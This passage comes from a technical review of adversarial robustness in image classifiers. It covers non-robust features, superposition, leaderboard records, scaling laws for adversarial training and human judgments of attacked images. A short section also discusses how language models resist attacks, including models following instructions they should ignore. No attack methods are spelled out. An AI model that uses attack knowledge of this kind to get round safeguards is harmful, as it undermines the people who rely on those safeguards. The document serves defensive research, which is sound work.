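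Crawford and colleagues then asked how common each kind is. For every successful attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they measured how much the change to the image affected the average output of four other networks trained from different random starting weights. If the effect was less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, they counted the attack as mostly exploiting a flaw specific to the attacked network. Such attacks made up 64% of the successful ones at a radius of 1 brightness step, 40% at 3 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps.

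Such flaws can still matter at the usual radius of 8 brightness steps, because a flaw within 1 step of an image is also within 8. The figures measure which weakness PGD exploits when both are available, and a network that ignored all the fragile patterns could still have the flaws.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also casts doubt on how real the patterns are. It compared four ways of training and found that the non-robust features of networks trained on labels are largely useless to networks that learn from images without labels. The features may be shortcuts specific to one kind of training. This weakens the claim that they are general properties of photographs, but not the claim that training on labels rewards them.

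*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another interpretation of the relabelling experiment. Superposition is the overlap between features, which Stevinson and colleagues also link to fragility. An attack can disturb one feature by slightly activating many useful features that overlap with it, and a network trained on the altered images may learn from this mixture of useful features. In toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For image networks, the paper has only indirect evidence. A method that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features worked better on adversarially trained ImageNet networks, as it should if those networks have less superposition.

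In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to join the two accounts. His toy data has 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, and the weak ones stand in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested, even where ordinary training kept all 100. But the design makes this outcome likely. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, while the attack's size is roughly 0.9 or more (a tenth of the average input's length), which is enough to swamp any weak feature. The toy networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than assign labels, so the link to fragile patterns in photographs remains a conjecture.

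## Measured robustness as models and datasets grow

Image classifiers have become much more robust on new inputs since 2018, while their training sets, parameter counts and compute have all grown. To see whether data or parameters contributed more, we need experiments that change one and hold the other fixed. All the accuracies below are for new inputs.

The usual yardstick is a public leaderboard, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *RobustBench* (2021). It scores every network with AutoAttack. It excludes defences that rely on randomness, on zero gradients or on an optimisation loop, because these often block gradient-based attacks without making the network much more robust. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. These are the most robust entries:

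| Data and radius | Robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All four records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), and none of them needed more data or a larger network than the record before it. Amini and colleagues took networks that others had trained adversarially, froze the weights and put a filter before each activation function. The filter replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average, which removes small variations that an attack could exploit. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from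 59.56% to 62.12%. The filter passes no gradient for the values it replaces, so part of these small gains could come from hindering gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, and its ImageNet figure is probably not the best published. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a ViT-g, a transformer with about a billion parameters, beat the previous $\ell_\infty$ record on ImageNet by 11.4 percentage points after adversarial training on DataComp-1B, about 1.4 billion web images. If the previous record was 59.56%, the new one is about 71%. The network, data and computing all grew together, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

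### Extra photographs and generated images

The first large gain from data came in 2019, when Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 and labelled them with a classifier trained on the labelled images. Their WRN-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 53.1% for the original TRADES network of the same year, which was larger but had no extra images.

Two later papers by Gowal and colleagues, from 2020 and 2021, allow closer comparisons. The robust accuracies are from Croce and colleagues' leaderboard.

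| Network | Parameters | Images added to the original 50,000 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-20 | about 185 million | none | 56.8% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | none | 57.1% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | extra photographs | 62.8% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | extra photographs | 65.9% |
| ResNet-18 | about 11 million | 100 million generated | 58.5% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 100 million generated | 63.4% |
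| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million generated | 66.1% |

With the original images alone, going from 185 to 267 million parameters raised robustness by 0.3 points. Adding extra photographs raised the larger network's robustness by almost 9 points. A network with 11 million parameters trained with generated images was more robust than one 24 times its size trained without them. With enough images, larger networks were more robust, by about 3 points with the extra photographs and by almost 8 points between the smallest and largest networks with generated images. The two papers used somewhat different training recipes, so small differences between the groups mean little.

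The generated images complicate the data explanation. Gowal and colleagues trained their generator only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, so it added no new photographs. Yet training on its output raised robust accuracy by about 9 points. The original data were sufficient for that gain, and direct adversarial training used them poorly, although the generator's design also built in assumptions about what images look like. In 2023 Wang, Pang and colleagues used a better generator, a diffusion model, and raised the robust accuracy of the same WRN-70-16 design to 70.7%.

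Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed:

| Share of generated images | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.9% | 77.2% |
| 10% | 62.6% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 94.4% |
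| 100% | 73.6% | 94.4% |

Only the generated images changed, so this is good evidence that they caused the 17-point gain. Part of the gain probably reflects robust overfitting in the network trained without them. That network passed over the same 50,000 photographs about a thousand times, and Wu, Song and colleagues always tested the final network instead of stopping training at its best point.

They also varied size and training time separately, this time using generated images throughout and testing with AutoAttack. Their smaller transformer, with a third of WRN-70-16's parameters, scored 71.3%. Neither increasing the size nor training longer did much alone. A transformer about the size of WRN-70-16 scored 72.2% after the same number of passes, and training the smaller one three times as long gave 72.5%. The larger transformer, with five times the original training, reached 74.97%, just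 below the leaderboard's record.

### A scaling law for robust training

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a network's loss to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, derived several for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8 brightness steps. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise it.

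Their main formula for the loss on attacked test images, for $p$ parameters and $N$ training examples, is

$$L(p,N)=\frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{N^{\beta}}+E .$$

The first term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the second is the loss added by the limited amount of data. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Because generated images are imperfect, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the images' quality. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match.

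They fitted the five constants to 40 runs on images from their best generator, then held these fixed and fitted the effect of quality to runs on three lower-quality datasets. The fitted formula also predicted the losses for two datasets they had left out of the fitting.

The formula tells us how to divide a computing budget $C$ between size and data. For these networks, training takes about $7822\,pN$ arithmetic operations, against about $6\,pN$ for an ordinary language model. A convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the image, and the attack makes each training step about nine times as expensive. Minimising the loss at a fixed budget gives

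$$p\propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad N\propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

and the fitted exponents are 0.48 and 0.52. With a hundred times the computing, the best choice is a network about 9 times larger and a dataset about 11 times larger. So for good generated images, parameters and data matter about equally. For the worst generator, another of their fitting methods gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, since adding more poor images does little good.

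By this reckoning, the record network of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the older network. They then trained a network with about 365 million parameters on 300 million distinct generated images, using over $10^{21}$ operations, and it scored 73.71%. Amini and colleagues later improved this network with their filter.

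Further gains by the same route would be slow. With perfect data, the fitted floor $E$ is 0.48, which corresponds to robust accuracy of about 90%. At $10^{25}$ operations, several thousand times what the record network used, the predicted loss is still 0.53. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network would need about $10^{30}$ operations to match people, which would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Better images would help more than extra computing alone, because images from one of the better existing generators, with an FID of 1.76, raise the floor to 0.56 however much computing is used.

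The ceiling is an extrapolation over nine powers of ten in computing, for one family of networks and one training method. A second formula, which allows for overfitting to poor images, puts the floor at 0.52 instead of 0.48. Other methods may not follow the same curve, since Amini and colleagues' filter gained 1.6 points with almost no extra computing. The fit is much better evidence about how to use the available computing than about the highest possible robust accuracy.

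### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling exists because some attacked images no longer show what their labels name. Their record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team classified about 64% of those images correctly on average. All three did at least 21% worse than on the unaltered versions, so the attack had changed what people could see. If people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling law.

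An image counted as valid if at least two of four judges (three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

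The human figure measures people's accuracy on images altered to fool the network. An attack designed against human vision might lower it further, so it is not people's own robust accuracy. The sample was also small and unblinded, consisting of three people from the team that proposed the explanation. Still, the invalid images make up about 7% of the test set, too many to blame on careless raters. An attack can fool an ordinary network long before the picture visibly changes, but to fool a very robust one it has to alter the visible content, and 8 brightness steps are sometimes enough to do that in a 32-by-32 image.

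If the classes are as well separated as the CIFAR-10 samples suggest, a perfectly robust classifier exists at this radius, so 90 per cent is not a mathematical limit. But that classifier would have to label some altered pictures of horses "horse" even when people see another animal in them. It would therefore score higher than people on the benchmark without being a better model of what the images show.

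### Robust ImageNet networks and the smoothness law

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, with their choice of effective dimension, suggested that a smooth fit of ImageNet needs $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. The leaderboard's best ImageNet network, a type of transformer called Swin-L, has about 197 million parameters, which is 50 to 500 times fewer than the estimate. The ViT-g with about 71% has 10 to 100 times fewer. Networks can evidently be substantially robust on new images at a radius of 4 brightness steps with fewer than $10^{10}$ parameters.

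This does not refute the law, because its minimum size applies only to networks that fit noise. A network trained on a billion web images need not fit every one, and the same is true of a CIFAR-10 network trained on 100 million generated images, each used once. These networks are becoming robust on new inputs without robustly memorising their training sets.

The estimate may also be too high. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measures a dimension of about 20 for the photographs in one ImageNet class, half the published estimate of 40. That would lower $Nd$ to about $2.8\times10^8$, close to the parameter count of a Swin-L, though the law may depend on a different dimension from this one, which is based on variance.

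No one knows whether $10^{10}$ parameters would close the remaining gap. The larger networks were more robust than the smaller ones, which broadly fits the law, but it also fits Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, in which increasing size has diminishing returns and there is no threshold.

### Comparing networks that differ in everything

Many claims about scale come from comparing already trained models, which differ in much more than size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests included colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the image, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings. For each model they recorded the *attack success rate*, the share of images classified correctly before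 the change that were misclassified after it.

Taken alone, ten times the data went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times the parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But the larger models had usually trained on more data, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, they got

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

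Most of the apparent benefit of more data came from the larger models usually trained on it. In the formula, model size accounts for about 27 points over the study's full range and data for 2.

This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which data mattered at least as much as model size, but the two kinds of study measure different things. Zimmerli and colleagues' changes are large and visible and do not depend on the model's gradients, so the results are weak evidence about the worst point in a small ball. Most of the models also had no adversarial training, which needs far more data. Adjusting for size does not adjust for architecture, image quality or training method. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many web images did no better. Within a single CLIP design (CLIP learns from images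 paired with captions), versions trained on more data were almost always more robust, so data probably matters more than the coefficient of 0.46 suggests.

The controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 are better evidence about robustness in a small ball around each input. They support a causal effect of both dataset size and model size, but they cover only one small dataset and use adversarial training throughout.

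### Language models

Size alone improves robustness less reliably in language models. According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary of *Scaling trends in language model robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), larger language models are more accurate on ordinary inputs but not consistently more robust. For a model of fixed size, an attacker currently gains more from extra computing than a defender does. However, extra computing for defence is more effective in larger models, so the advantage could eventually pass to the defender.

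Robustness can also improve when a model uses more computation at inference time. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI let two reasoning models compute for longer before answering, without any adversarial training. Success rates fell for a variety of attacks, in many cases towards zero, though some attacks continued to work. A fixed image classifier can't be made more robust this way because it uses the same amount of computation on every input.

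Robustness on these tasks is only loosely comparable with robustness in a small ball. An attacker on a language model can usually add or rewrite whole passages, so there is no radius within which the right answer must stay the same. There is often no single correct label either, so someone has to judge whether a response breaks a rule. A language model may also fail because it follows an instruction it should have ignored, which differs from misreading an input that has hardly changed. Xiong and colleagues noted in 2023 that most studies of data and robustness used only images, so there was already little evidence on how data affects the robustness of text models.

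### The dimension of what a network calls a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli examine how the set of inputs that a network assigns to each class with probability above 0.9 changes as networks become more robust. To sample the set for "cat", for example, they start from an image of random noise and change it step by step to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. They repeat this with up to a million different noise images.

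They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy. If $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the *participation ratio* is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 2 when two directions have equal variance and about 1.2 when one has nine times the variance of the other, since the samples then lie almost on a line. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave lower values but a similar ranking of networks.

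| Images in one class | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

The paper calls the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If the "cat" set spreads in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to it. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with lower dimensions, and a group of ImageNet networks followed the same trend. Samples from most sets look like noise to people. Recognisable dogs, horses and deer appeared only for the most robust networks, in the classes whose sets had the lowest dimensions.

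These measurements favour an explanation based on training over one based on network size. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the table is a WRN-28-10. Another network of the same design, trained adversarially with extra images, has a robust accuracy of 60.0% and participation ratios of about 300 for dogs and horses. The same number of parameters can therefore give very different sets. Nor does a large dataset help without adversarial training. For CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, the set for "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000, and a string of meaningless letters gave about the same result. (The threshold for CLIP was twice the score that ordinary photographs reach, so these sets contain few real photographs.)

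It is less clear that high dimension causes fragility. Every sample starts as noise spread equally over all 3,072 directions. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change to the noise makes it confidently predict "cat", the samples are still nearly pure noise, and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. The dimension is then partly a measure of fragility, so we should expect the two to correlate. The fixed 90% confidence threshold also affects networks differently. Robust networks usually give only 60% to 70% probability to the correct class on CIFAR-10 photographs that they classify correctly, so a sample must be an unusually strong example to reach 90%, whereas standard networks routinely give real photographs that much confidence.

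The paper supports the causal claim with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid with $k$ dimensions. The squared distance from a random image to the flat $k$-dimensional space containing the ellipsoid is about $(3072-k)/6$ on average. For $k=3{,}060$ this is 2, which is small enough for a change of 8 brightness steps to cover, since the squared $\ell_2$ length of such a change is at most 3. For $k=250$ the squared distance is 470, and for $k=10$ it is 510. The model explains why networks are fragile when the sets fill the space, but it does little to explain why the most robust networks, at 250 dimensions, still fail on more than a quarter of attacked images. Training a network specifically to reduce the dimension, with the architecture and data held fixed, would test whether this makes the network more robust. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.
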